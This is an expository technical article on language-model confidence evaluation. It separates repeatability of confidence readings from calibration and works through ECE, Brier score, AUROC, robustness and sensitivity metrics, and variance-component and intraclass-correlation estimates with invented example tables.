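# Separating measurement reliability from calibration when scoring language model confidence

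## Confidence readings, calibration scores and repeatability

A language model can give a number for how likely its answer is to be right. Developers use these numbers to decide which answers to show, withhold or pass to a person for checking. Researchers usually judge the numbers by their calibration. If a well-calibrated model gives many answers a confidence of 0.8, about 80% of them should be correct. Researchers pay less attention to repeatability, which is whether the same answer would get the same number if the model were asked again.

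Suppose a model is asked in which year the Suez Canal opened and correctly answers "1869". Asked for its confidence in that answer, it states 0.90. A second run of the same prompt gives 0.70, and a reworded prompt gives 0.80. One common score, the squared difference between confidence and correctness, is 0.01, 0.09 and 0.04 respectively for these three readings, although the answer is the same. If an evaluation collects only one reading per question, it is not obvious whether the resulting score describes the model or only that run under that prompt.

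Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, held the answers to 99 trivia questions fixed and asked two models for their confidence again with equivalent prompts. The models' stated confidence changed by 0.043 to 0.084 on average, and for 4% to 9% of the answers it crossed a threshold of 0.8 only because the prompt changed.

### How a confidence reading comes about

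Here, an item is one question and the model's answer, marked right or wrong. A confidence reading is one number between 0 and 1 for that item, obtained under one prompt on one run.

The simplest way to get a confidence reading is to ask the model for one. The confidence it states in its output is called verbalized confidence. The prompts used to get it vary considerably. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) uses a prompt that requests the answer and a probability between 0.0 and 1.0 in the same reply. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) requests an integer from 0 to 100 in a separate call after the model has answered. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) has the model pick one of ten labels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each of which stands for a tenth of the scale.

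Researchers can measure token confidence without asking the model how confident it is. A model generates text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. If an answer consists of two tokens with probabilities 0.90 and 0.40, the whole answer has probability 0.90 × 0.40 = 0.36. Long answers get small products regardless of their quality, so researchers often use the geometric mean of the token probabilities instead, which here is √0.36 = 0.60.

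Because this is a calculation on a fixed answer, repeating it gives nearly the same result. Kim and Kang found differences of at most 0.010 between two scorings of the same string, which they attributed to batch processing. But the probabilities depend on the text before the answer. Across five open models and four datasets, the same answers had a mean token confidence of 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced them.

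Other ways to measure confidence include agreement between repeated answers and small classifiers trained on a model's internal activations. In another method, P(True), the model is given its own answer and chooses between "true" and "false", and the probability of "true" is the confidence reading. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, compared several of these measures on the same conversations and found that one more message from the user lowered calibration error for verbalized confidence, raised it for token confidence and did not change it for P(True). A calibration score therefore applies to only one kind of reading, so an evaluation has to state which kind it used.

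### Calibration and three scores

A set of readings is calibrated if, among the items with confidence *p*, a fraction *p* are correct. A single reading cannot be calibrated by itself, because a single answer is either right or wrong. Calibration is also separate from accuracy, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*. For example, a model that always gives 0.7 and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated.

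Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the items into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy over the bins:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of items in bin $b$, $N$ the number of items in all, $\mathrm{acc}_b$ the share of correct answers in the bin and $\mathrm{conf}_b$ its mean confidence. With 100 invented items and four bins:

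| Bin | Items | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| 0.25 to 0.50 | 20 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| 0.50 to 0.75 | 30 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 40 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.060 |

The ECE is 0.085, and most of it comes from overconfidence in the top bin. Ten bins of equal width are a common choice, but the ECE depends somewhat on the binning. A larger weakness is that a model can reach an ECE of zero by giving every item the same confidence, if that confidence equals its overall accuracy.

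The Brier score avoids bins. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence $c_i$ and the mark $y_i$, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, where a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. If a model gives two correct answers with confidence 0.9 and 0.6, and two wrong ones with 0.6 and 0.2, the squared differences are 0.01, 0.16, 0.36 and 0.04, and the score is 0.1425. Lower is better, and a constant confidence of 0.5 always scores 0.25. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by giving the true probability.

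It is tempting to read a low Brier score as good calibration. Hoessly (2025), in *On Misconceptions About the Brier Score in Binary Prediction Models*, shows by simulation why that fails. Perfect predictions scored about 0.167 when the true risks were spread evenly between 0 and 1. In another population, where the outcomes were easier to foresee, predictions with an upward bias of 0.1 scored 0.064. The biased predictions got much the better score because the Brier score mixes calibration with the difficulty of the items and with how well the readings separate right answers from wrong ones. (The score splits into parts that measure these things, a matter for the section on the Brier score.)

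AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures only the separation. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. The four answers above make four such pairs. Three are in the right order and one is a tie at 0.6, so the AUROC is 3.5/4 = 0.875. Halving all four confidences leaves the AUROC at 0.875 but worsens the Brier score to 0.223. The rule about ties matters because verbalized confidence produces many of them. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, found that Qwen3-32B used only eight different values on one dataset, and that more than half of its readings were exactly 95%.

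A method can score perfectly on one measure and no better than chance on another. In a simulation in *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026), a method that gave every answer a confidence of 0.5 had a perfect ECE of 0.00, a Brier score of 0.25 and a chance-level AUROC of 0.50.

### A reading as an expected value plus error

All three formulas take one confidence per item as given, but test theory, the branch of psychology concerned with how well tests measure, assumes that a second measurement would have come out differently. Each item has an expected reading, which is its average over all the runs and prompts that the evaluator counts as equivalent. An actual reading is this average plus an error, and the errors average out to zero over many readings. If the expected reading for the Suez Canal answer is 0.80, the three readings had errors of +0.10, −0.10 and 0.

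Test theory calls the expected reading the "true score", which is a misleading name here. An item's expected reading can be 0.80 even when answers of that sort are right only 60% of the time. This overconfidence is part of the expected reading, so no number of repetitions will remove it.

Two standard checks for measurement error are test-retest reliability, which is consistency across independent runs with the same prompt and settings, and parallel-forms reliability, which is consistency across prompts that differ in wording but not in meaning. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, applies both to language models and warns against the popular shortcut of setting the temperature (the parameter that controls randomness in the output) to 0 instead of retesting. Hardware rounding and unannounced model updates can still change the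 output at that setting, and so can changes in the wording of the prompt.

*Look It Up* (2025) includes a small parallel-forms check. On 100 queries, two wordings of the confidence request gave readings that correlated at 0.84 to 0.88 for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet. This is fairly good evidence that the items keep a similar order under either wording, but weaker evidence that calibration is stable, since a wording that added 0.10 to every reading would leave the correlation unchanged and could change the ECE a lot.

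Repeatability and calibration can fail separately. Here is an invented model with three runs on four items:

| Item | Mark | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| B | wrong | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| C | right | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| D | wrong | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.92 |

No confidence reading changes by more than 0.01 between runs. The model is also badly overconfident, with a mean confidence of 0.94 and an accuracy of 0.50. The ten-bin ECE is 0.44 on every run.

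A second invented model uses only two values, on eight items:

| Item | Mark | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| B | right | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| C | right | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| D | right | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| E | wrong | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| F | wrong | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| G | wrong | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| H | wrong | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

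On every run, three of the four items at 0.75 are right and so is one of the four at 0.25, so the ECE is zero. Yet the confidence for six of the eight items changes by 0.50 between runs, and a user who accepts answers above 0.5 would accept item B on Monday and reject it on Wednesday. The Brier score (0.1875) and the AUROC (0.75) also stay the same, so comparing overall scores across repeated evaluations would not reveal these changes.

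This example also gives a first answer to the question about the Suez Canal readings. The ECE of zero correctly describes single readings, since an answer that this model gives a 0.75 on one run has a three in four chance of being right. It does not describe the items' expected readings. When each item's three runs are averaged, the ECE of the averages is 0.375, because items B, C and D now stand at 0.58 and are all correct. The figure is extreme because there are only eight items, but the two ECEs differ in larger samples too.

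### Two meanings of "reliability"

The word "reliability" can be confusing here because forecasters have long used it to mean calibration. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) explains that a weather forecast is reliable if rain falls on a fraction *p* of the occasions on which the forecast was *p*. Always forecasting the long-run frequency of rain is reliable in this sense, but nearly useless. The part of the Brier score that measures miscalibration is therefore called the "reliability term", and the plot of accuracy against confidence, bin by bin, is called the "reliability diagram", though neither concerns repeatability.

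Research on language models uses "reliability" in both senses. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) uses the test-theory sense. Its reliability figures describe agreement among ten repeated runs, explicitly not agreement with the human respondent's answer. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, use the forecasting sense. Their reliability term for verbalized confidence in small Qwen2.5 models is 0.0017, close to perfect, largely because the calibrated scores cluster near the overall share of correct answers. In the same experiments, three ways of asking for confidence gave readings whose rank correlations ranged from −0.07 to 0.25. Verbalized confidence in that study was therefore reliable in the forecasting sense but very unreliable in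 the test-theory sense.

From here on, "reliability" means only repeatability, specifically the share of the variance in readings that comes from differences between items. "Calibration term" means the part of the Brier score that forecasters call reliability.

### Readings per item in ConfidenceBench

Many evaluations measure neither property. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the technical reports and model cards of nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. ConfidenceBench, a benchmark built for the purpose and described in *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), does considerably better. It puts 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions to 15 models. A single prompt asks for an answer letter and a confidence from 0 to 100 as a whole number, and each model answers the full set three times at temperature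 1.0.

Each question has three readings, which is more than the formulas require. The benchmark computes each score once per run and gives the mean and standard deviation over the runs. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 has a Brier score of 0.103 with a standard deviation of 0.006, and GPT-5 at low reasoning effort has an ECE of 0.078 with a standard deviation of 0.027. These standard deviations show how much the overall scores vary between runs, but they contain very little information about single questions, because independent errors mostly cancel in a mean over 200 questions. If the squared error on each question varied from run to run with a standard deviation of 0.15, the standard deviation of the Brier score would be only 0.15/√200, or about 0.011, which is well within the range that ffrench-Constant and colleagues found (0.001 to 0.021).

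The design limits further analysis of reliability because it uses a single prompt, which leaves parallel forms untested, and because the model chooses its answer anew on every run. Three readings for one question may therefore belong to different answers, in which case a change in confidence is not evidence of measurement error. The benchmark also records each refusal as a random answer with 25% confidence, so almost a fifth of GPT-5 Nano's readings are perfectly repeatable numbers that the model never gave. Anyone with the raw runs could select the questions on which a model picked the same letter all three times and measure the spread of the three probabilities for each question. This would probably understate the overall spread, because it would exclude the questions on which the model changed its answer.

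## Which changes in confidence count as measurement error

In ConfidenceBench, a model chooses its answer anew on every run. Suppose it answers "1869" to the Suez Canal question and states a confidence of 0.90, then answers "1859" on the next run and states 0.40. This drop is not measurement error, because the second answer is less likely to be right, and staying at 0.90 would have been worse. If the model had answered "1869" both times, the same drop would have been measurement error, because nothing that affects whether the answer is right had changed.

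Before classifying a change in confidence as measurement error, the evaluator has to specify what the confidence is meant to describe, for example the probability that a particular answer to a particular question is correct. The change is measurement error if this target stayed the same, but not if the confidence changed because the target did.

Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, define the target confidence over meanings instead of strings. They write it as $c([x],[y])$, where $[x]$ stands for all wordings of a question and $[y]$ for all wordings of an answer, so rewording either one should not change the confidence. They use this definition as a standard to compare readings with, and do not assume that a model really has such probabilities.

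They also distinguish this probability from the frequency with which a model produces an answer. A model that answers "1869" in 12 of 16 samples has a frequency of 0.75, but this equals its confidence only under the strong assumption that variation between samples reflects uncertainty about the world. In the trivia experiment by Meyer and colleagues, DeepSeek made nine errors, and in four of them all three additional samples supported the wrong answer.

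### Robustness, stability and sensitivity

Xia and colleagues turn similar requirements into three scores. A method of measuring confidence is robust if its readings for the same answer differ by no more than a small tolerance ε across equivalent prompts. It is stable if answers with the same meaning get readings within ε of each other under a single prompt. It is sensitive if answers with different meanings get readings more than ε apart.

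To score robustness, they collect an answer and a reading under each of ten prompts and keep only the prompts whose answer means the same as the answer to the default prompt. With $I_i$ for the prompts kept for question $i$, and $c_{im}$ for the reading under prompt $m$,

$$\text{Robustness} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathrm{SD}\bigl(\{c_{im}\}_{m\in I_i}\bigr)$$

For the other two scores they sample ten answers under one prompt and group them by meaning. $L_i$ is the largest group and $S_i$ the smallest:

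$$\text{Stability} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathrm{SD}\bigl(\{c(y)\}_{y\in L_i}\bigr)$$

$$\text{Sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \bigl|\Delta(L_i,S_i)-\Delta(L_i,L_i)\bigr|$$

Here $\Delta(A,B)$ is the average absolute difference in confidence over all pairs with one answer from $A$ and one from $B$. For example, suppose the largest group has readings of 0.90 and 0.80 and the smallest has a single reading of 0.40. The standard deviation in the largest group is 0.05, so stability is 0.95. The average difference between the groups is 0.45, and the average difference within the largest group, counting each answer's comparison with itself, is 0.05, so sensitivity is 0.40.

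None of these scores uses the marks, so they can be computed for questions without a known answer. They can also differ sharply from the usual scores, which Xia and colleagues demonstrate with a simulation of 100,000 questions and ten answers to each. Every question has a difficulty *d* between 0 and 1, and each answer is correct with probability 1 − *d*. Four artificial estimators then supply the confidence:

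| Estimator | Confidence it gives | ECE | Brier | AUROC | Stability | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | The answer's mark, 1 or 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Constant | 1 − *d* for every answer to the question | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Random | 1 with probability 1 − *d*, otherwise 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.18 |
| Prior | 0.5 for everything | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

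The constant estimator does well on all three usual scores without any information about the answer. It assigns the same confidence to a right and a wrong answer to the same question, and only the sensitivity score detects this.

The random estimator has no information about the answer either, yet its sensitivity is 0.18. The formula takes an absolute value for each question, so noise raises the score whether or not confidence changes with the meaning. A sensitivity above zero is therefore weak evidence that it does, unless stability is also high.

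The main experiment covers ten methods, 11 models and four sets of factual questions, with 1,000 test questions from each set. GPT-4o judged which answers meant the same, and two human reviewers approved 97.5% and 96.5% of a sample of its groupings. These are the averages over models for five of the methods on PopQA, the hardest of the four sets:

| Method | ECE | Robustness | Stability | Sensitivity |
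|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized confidence | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.07 |
| Token confidence | 0.39 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.20 |
| P(True) | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.25 |
| SAPLMA (classifier on activations at the end of the answer) | 0.14 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| P(IK) (classifier on activations at the end of the question) | 0.08 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Most of the methods are robust and stable, but their confidence scores barely change when the meaning of the answer changes. Across all the results, stability and sensitivity to meaning have a rank correlation of about −0.80. Methods whose confidence scores hardly move do well on stability but badly on sensitivity, so a small spread can be misleading, especially when most scores are near the top of the scale.

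The definition of sensitivity is too strict if the target is correctness, because two different wrong answers, such as "1859" and "1901", should both get a confidence near zero. A fairer test is whether confidence differs more when one answer is right and the other is wrong. For P(True), sensitivity rose from 0.231 when both answers were right or both were wrong to 0.347 when only one was right. For verbalized confidence, it barely changed, from 0.084 to 0.089, so the low sensitivity of verbalized confidence is a real weakness.

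A model's stated confidence depends at least partly on its answer, even if the number varies little between a right answer and a wrong one. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports experiments on the internal activations of models such as Gemma 3 27B. When the experimenters blocked or swapped information at different positions, they found that the model gathers confidence from the tokens of its answer, stores it just after the answer and retrieves it to state a number.

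A high average robustness can also hide large errors on single items. When asked which element has the symbol Ti, Mistral's 123-billion-parameter model gave an equivalent answer under all ten prompts, but its verbalized confidence was 1.00 under five of them and 0.00 under the other five. The robustness for that item is 0.50. If 2% of items had this robustness and confidence on the rest never changed, the average would still be 0.99.

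### Confidence in a response and confidence in the model

P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", has a sensitivity of exactly zero because its classifier receives only the question. Xia and colleagues count this against it, but P(IK) estimates a different quantity, the probability that the model will be able to answer.

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish capability calibration from response calibration in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*. Response calibration compares confidence with the correctness of a single response. Capability calibration compares it with the model's expected accuracy on the question, $\mu$, which is the share of responses that would be correct if the model answered the question many times. They estimate $\mu$ from 100 responses per question.

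If a model answers a question correctly 70% of the time, the ideal confidence in a response is 1 if that response is correct and 0 if it is not. But the ideal confidence in the model's ability to answer the question is 0.70, whichever response it gives.

The two targets also give different Brier scores. When the confidence $s_i$ is the same for every response to question $i$, Yang and colleagues prove that

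$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (s_i-\mu_i)^2 \;=\; \mathbb{E}\bigl[\text{response Brier score}\bigr] \;-\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mu_i(1-\mu_i)$$

The last term is the variance of correctness. With $\mu = 0.70$ and a confidence of 0.70, the left side is 0, but the expected Brier score against single responses is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, all of it due to chance in which response the model produced. Xia and colleagues' constant estimator scores 0.17 for the same reason. That score is the average of *d*(1 − *d*), and against expected accuracy the estimator would have a perfect score of zero. An estimator can therefore predict perfectly how often the model will succeed without being any help in choosing between two answers.

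The right target depends on the use. To decide whether to show a particular answer to a user, a developer needs the model's confidence in that response. To decide which questions to send to a stronger model, or how many attempts to make, the developer needs expected accuracy. If a fifth of a model's responses to a question are correct, eight attempts will include at least one correct response with probability 1 − 0.8⁸, or about 0.83. Whether a single response is correct is a poor guide to this. When Yang and colleagues used the true correctness of single responses to predict the success of 64 attempts by Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems, the mean squared error was 0.154. A simple classifier trained to predict expected accuracy had an error of 0.013.

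The same change in a reading can be an error for one target and correct for the other:

| What changes | Confidence in one response | Confidence in expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| New run, same answer | Error | Error |
| New run, answer with a different meaning | Free to change | Error |
| Question reworded, same meaning and same answer | Error | Free to change if accuracy differs between the wordings |
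| Confidence request reworded, same meaning | Error | Error |
| New evidence in the prompt | Free to change | Free to change |

In the third row, expected accuracy is for a model answering a particular prompt, and models do not always answer two wordings of a question equally well. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on four benchmarks and found that answers frequently depended on the exact wording, even for questions a model had answered correctly in their original form. An evaluator who wants confidence in expected accuracy therefore has to specify the wording or set of wordings.

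For confidence in one response, the same finding means that rewording the question often produces a new item. Xia and colleagues had to drop from 12% of prompts on TriviaQA to 36% on PopQA because the answer had changed. Their score is also somewhat ambiguous because the answer's wording can vary between prompts. SAPLMA gave the Llama answer "Concave lens" a confidence of 0.07 and the Llama answer "Concave" a confidence of 1.00. A fixed-answer design, which keeps the answer and its mark the same while measuring confidence again, removes this problem for response confidence.

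### What repeated runs leave out

A test-retest check repeats a single prompt, so it captures only some of the changes in the table. Suppose one prompt gives readings of 0.90, 0.91 and 0.90 for an answer, and an equivalent prompt gives 0.70, 0.70 and 0.71. Each prompt looks almost perfectly repeatable by itself. Running the first a hundred more times would only give a more precise estimate of its average, and would not reveal the gap of about 0.20 between the two prompts.

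Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, measured how large this gap can be. Seven models labeled 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech under 12 task designs, with three runs of each. The designs differed in three ways:

- The model labeled offensive language first, hate speech first, or each in a separate call.
- It received one tweet at a time or six together.
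- It gave labels alone or labels with a confidence from 0% to 100%.

They measured agreement with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The median was 0.91 between runs of the same design and 0.76 between designs, even though the comparison between designs used the most common label from the three runs, which should have removed some of the run-to-run noise. These figures describe labels, not confidence. The basic instructions also stayed the same throughout, so changes in their wording would add further disagreement.

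The effect on an estimate was much larger than one would expect from the two kappas. For the share of offensive tweets, sampling error alone gave a 95% interval of ±1.5 percentage points. Including the variation between runs widened it to ±1.6 points, but including the variation between task designs widened it to ±11.1 points, so repeating a single design would have missed almost all of the uncertainty.

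Reiter and colleagues also examined the stated confidence. They calculated ECE in the usual way but replaced correctness with agreement, using four different targets:

| Confidence compared with agreement with | ECE, offensive language | ECE, hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Another run of the same design | 0.074 | 0.096 |
| The same model under another design | 0.050 | 0.059 |
| One human annotator | 0.218 | 0.163 |
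| The majority of human annotators | 0.160 | 0.111 |

The same readings look fairly well calibrated or badly calibrated depending on the target. In the words of the paper, a confidence score "has no target-independent interpretation".

Reiter and colleagues' conclusion that stated confidence does not measure stability across designs seems too strong. ECE is lowest when stability across designs is the target, and low confidence was a useful sign that a label would change under another design, with an AUROC between 0.68 and 0.93 depending on the model and the label. But confidence also depended on the design. When the models received six tweets together, their mean confidence in the offensive-language labels fell by 6.6 percentage points, with a drop in all seven models. Some of the batched answers lacked a usable confidence score, which may have affected the size of the difference.

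Even asking for confidence raised the share of tweets labeled offensive by 2.3 percentage points and lowered the share labeled hate speech by 1.0 point. An evaluation that collects the answer and the confidence in one reply may therefore change the answer.

The opposite mistake is to compare prompts without repeating any of them. Matta and colleagues measured confidence as the share of 16 sampled answers that agreed, and found an average difference of 0.163 between two paraphrases of the same question. Some of this difference must be chance, because two independent sets of 16 samples would differ by about 0.14 on average even if the true share were 0.50 under both wordings. Wording probably matters too, because in a further test on six models the differences grew when the number of samples rose from 4 to 16, which chance alone would not produce. A second set of samples under the same wording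 would have separated the two effects. *Compared to What?* (2026), a paper on experiments that change one detail of a prompt, includes such a check. It reruns the unchanged prompt to measure the variation between runs, which a real effect should exceed.

### When a reworded prompt is a different question

Someone could object that no two prompts are equivalent, because a model responds to the exact text. Rewording a question would then make it a new question, which could get a different confidence score without any measurement error. If this were right, only the variation between identical runs would count as error.

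The objection is right about some changes. One test is to imagine a person who knows how often the model is right and who reads both versions. If this person would have a reason to give two different probabilities, the difference in the readings is not necessarily an error. There are several ways in which this can happen:

- The standard for a correct answer changes. "When did the Suez Canal open?" and "When did work on the Suez Canal begin?" have different answers.
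- The prompt adds evidence, such as a passage from an encyclopedia.
- The request concerns another quantity. Yang and colleagues had models state the probability that they could answer a question, whereas most evaluators request the probability that a given answer is correct. The two requests look alike but have different targets.

Replacing "Provide an answer for the question" with "Answer the question" does none of these things. If the answer stays the same but the confidence changes, the change is measurement error.

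Changes that depend on who gave the answer are harder to classify. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compares a model's confidence in the same answer when it appears in the model's own message and in the user's. Whether "1869" is correct does not depend on who wrote it, which suggests that any difference is error. But a user's choice to propose an answer can be evidence about whether it is correct, if users tend to be right or tend to propose answers they doubt. An evaluator who wants to know how a model judges its own answers should keep them in the model's message and treat the other version as a separate condition.

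A change of response scale is also a borderline case. When Xia and colleagues varied only the instructions for answering, verbalized confidence had an average standard deviation of 0.014 (a robustness of 0.986). When they varied the request for confidence instead, the average standard deviation was 0.087 (a robustness of 0.913). Their seven requests included numerical scales and lists of phrases, and they assigned a number to each phrase, such as 0.95 for "Almost certain". A model that states 1.0 on one scale and picks "Almost certain" on the other has not necessarily changed its estimate, because the difference of 0.05 comes from the conversion. The difference still counts as measurement error if the evaluator treats the two formats as interchangeable, but it is not evidence that the model is inconsistent.

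It is also unclear what stated confidence describes. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* found that in four models, stated confidence predicted whether the model would later commit to its answer or abstain much better than it predicted whether the answer was right. If confidence expresses a readiness to commit, a prompt that stresses the consequences of mistakes could reasonably lower it. Whether that drop counts as an error depends on the number's intended use, whatever process produces it. For an evaluator who uses the number as a probability of being correct, the drop is an error, because the consequences of a mistake do not make "1869" any less likely to be true.

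Evaluators can check whether reworded prompts are equivalent before measuring confidence. For *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a study of models that grade text, three annotators judged whether both prompts in each reworded pair required the same task, and they agreed well (kappa = 0.78). Kappa measures only agreement among the annotators, so an evaluator should also report how many pairs the annotators judged equivalent. This check is better than a similarity score from a language model, because prompts with nearly identical wording can require different tasks.

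In doubtful cases, comparing an edit's effect with that of harmless paraphrases that change about as many tokens can help, as *Compared to What?* does. If replacing "probability" with "certainty" changed confidence much more than such paraphrases do, the replacement might have changed the meaning of the question. This is only a hint, since a model can also change its confidence too much in response to an edit that doesn't affect the meaning.

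An evaluator can treat each wording as a separate question, but then a calibration score for one prompt applies only to that prompt. A developer can't use it to judge how well calibrated the model is for users who phrase the same question differently.

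## How reliability is estimated from repeated readings

An evaluator who has settled which prompts count as equivalent can estimate reliability from a table of readings. Each row is an item, whose answer and mark stay fixed, and each column is one run of one prompt. Here is an invented table with three items, two prompts and two runs per prompt:

| Item | Prompt 1, first run | Prompt 1, second run | Prompt 2, first run | Prompt 2, second run | Mean |
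|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The readings vary for four reasons. The items differ, with means from 0.40 to 0.80. The prompts also differ, with a mean of 0.65 for prompt 1 and 0.55 for prompt 2. Changing from prompt 1 to prompt 2 affects some items more than others, lowering A by 0.20 and C by 0.10 but leaving B unchanged. Statisticians call this an interaction between item and prompt. Finally, readings of the same item under the same prompt differ between runs.

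In symbols, the reading for item $i$ under prompt $p$ on run $r$ is

$$c_{ipr} = \mu + a_i + b_p + (ab)_{ip} + e_{ipr}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall mean, $a_i$ is item $i$'s distance from that mean, $b_p$ is the shift that prompt $p$ causes in all items, $(ab)_{ip}$ is the extra shift for item $i$ under prompt $p$, and $e_{ipr}$ is the error of run $r$. The variances of the last four terms are called variance components: $\sigma^2_I$ for items, $\sigma^2_P$ for prompts, $\sigma^2_{IP}$ for the interaction and $\sigma^2_R$ for runs. If the terms are uncorrelated, the components add up to the total variance of single readings.

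### From the table to variance components

The calculation starts with the runs, because their noise is also present in every average.

1. **Runs.** The two readings in each cell are 0.10 apart, which is a variance of 0.0050. All six cells have the same variance, so $\sigma^2_R$ is 0.0050.
2. **Interaction.** Item A has a mean of 0.80, and prompt 1 is 0.05 above the overall mean, so A should average 0.85 under prompt 1. It averages 0.90, which leaves a remainder of +0.05. The squares of the six remainders add up to 0.0100. Dividing by (3 − 1) × (2 − 1) = 2 degrees of freedom gives 0.0050. An average of two runs still has a noise variance of 0.0050/2 = 0.0025, so $\sigma^2_{IP}$ is 0.0050 − 0.0025 = 0.0025.
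3. **Items.** The item means have a variance of 0.0400. Each is an average over two prompts, so 0.0050/2 = 0.0025 of this is error, and $\sigma^2_I$ is 0.0375.
4. **Prompts.** The prompt means have a variance of 0.0050. Each is an average over three items, so 0.0050/3 = 0.0017 of this is error, and $\sigma^2_P$ is 0.0033.

Textbooks usually write the same steps with the mean squares from an analysis of variance. With $n_I$ items, $n_P$ prompts and $n_R$ runs per cell,

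$$\sigma^2_R = MS_R, \qquad \sigma^2_{IP} = \frac{MS_{IP}-MS_R}{n_R}$$

$$\sigma^2_I = \frac{MS_I-MS_{IP}}{n_P\,n_R}, \qquad \sigma^2_P = \frac{MS_P-MS_{IP}}{n_I\,n_R}$$

These subtractions can give a negative variance by chance, especially in a small table. Evaluators normally set it to zero.

A mixed model, which estimates all the components together, is more convenient for large or incomplete tables. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, a tutorial on using language models to rate learners' English, fits one with the R package lme4. For confidence readings the formula would be

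`confidence ~ 1 + (1|item) + (1|prompt) + (1|item:prompt)`

and the residual variance would be $\sigma^2_R$. In Kishore's simulated data, the mixed model agreed with the analysis of variance to three decimals, and deleting 3% of the ratings at random changed no component by more than 0.001. Missing confidence readings are probably less harmless, because models don't refuse at random.

An evaluator needs at least two runs per cell to separate noise between runs from other variation. *Brittlebench* (2026), a study of how changes to a prompt affect accuracy, has only one run per item and prompt change, so its estimate of variation within items includes any noise between runs. Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, have the same problem with ratings of school lessons and can't separate the highest-order interaction from residual noise. With one run per cell, an evaluator can still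 estimate the reliability of a single reading, but can't tell whether more runs or more prompts would improve it.

### Intraclass correlation and within-item spread

Three items and two prompts are far too few for a useful estimate. The calculations from here on use a larger invented evaluation with a mean confidence of 0.50 and these components:

| Source | Variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
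| Items | 0.0400 | 0.20 |
| Prompt averages | 0.0025 | 0.05 |
| Item-by-prompt interaction | 0.0100 | 0.10 |
| Runs | 0.0125 | 0.11 |

The intraclass correlation is a standard estimate of reliability. Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, distinguish a consistency form from an absolute-agreement form. For single readings under different prompts, they are

$$\text{ICC}_{\text{consistency}} = \frac{\sigma^2_I}{\sigma^2_I+\sigma^2_{IP}+\sigma^2_R} = \frac{0.0400}{0.0625} = 0.64$$

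$$\text{ICC}_{\text{agreement}} = \frac{\sigma^2_I}{\sigma^2_I+\sigma^2_P+\sigma^2_{IP}+\sigma^2_R} = \frac{0.0400}{0.0650} = 0.615$$

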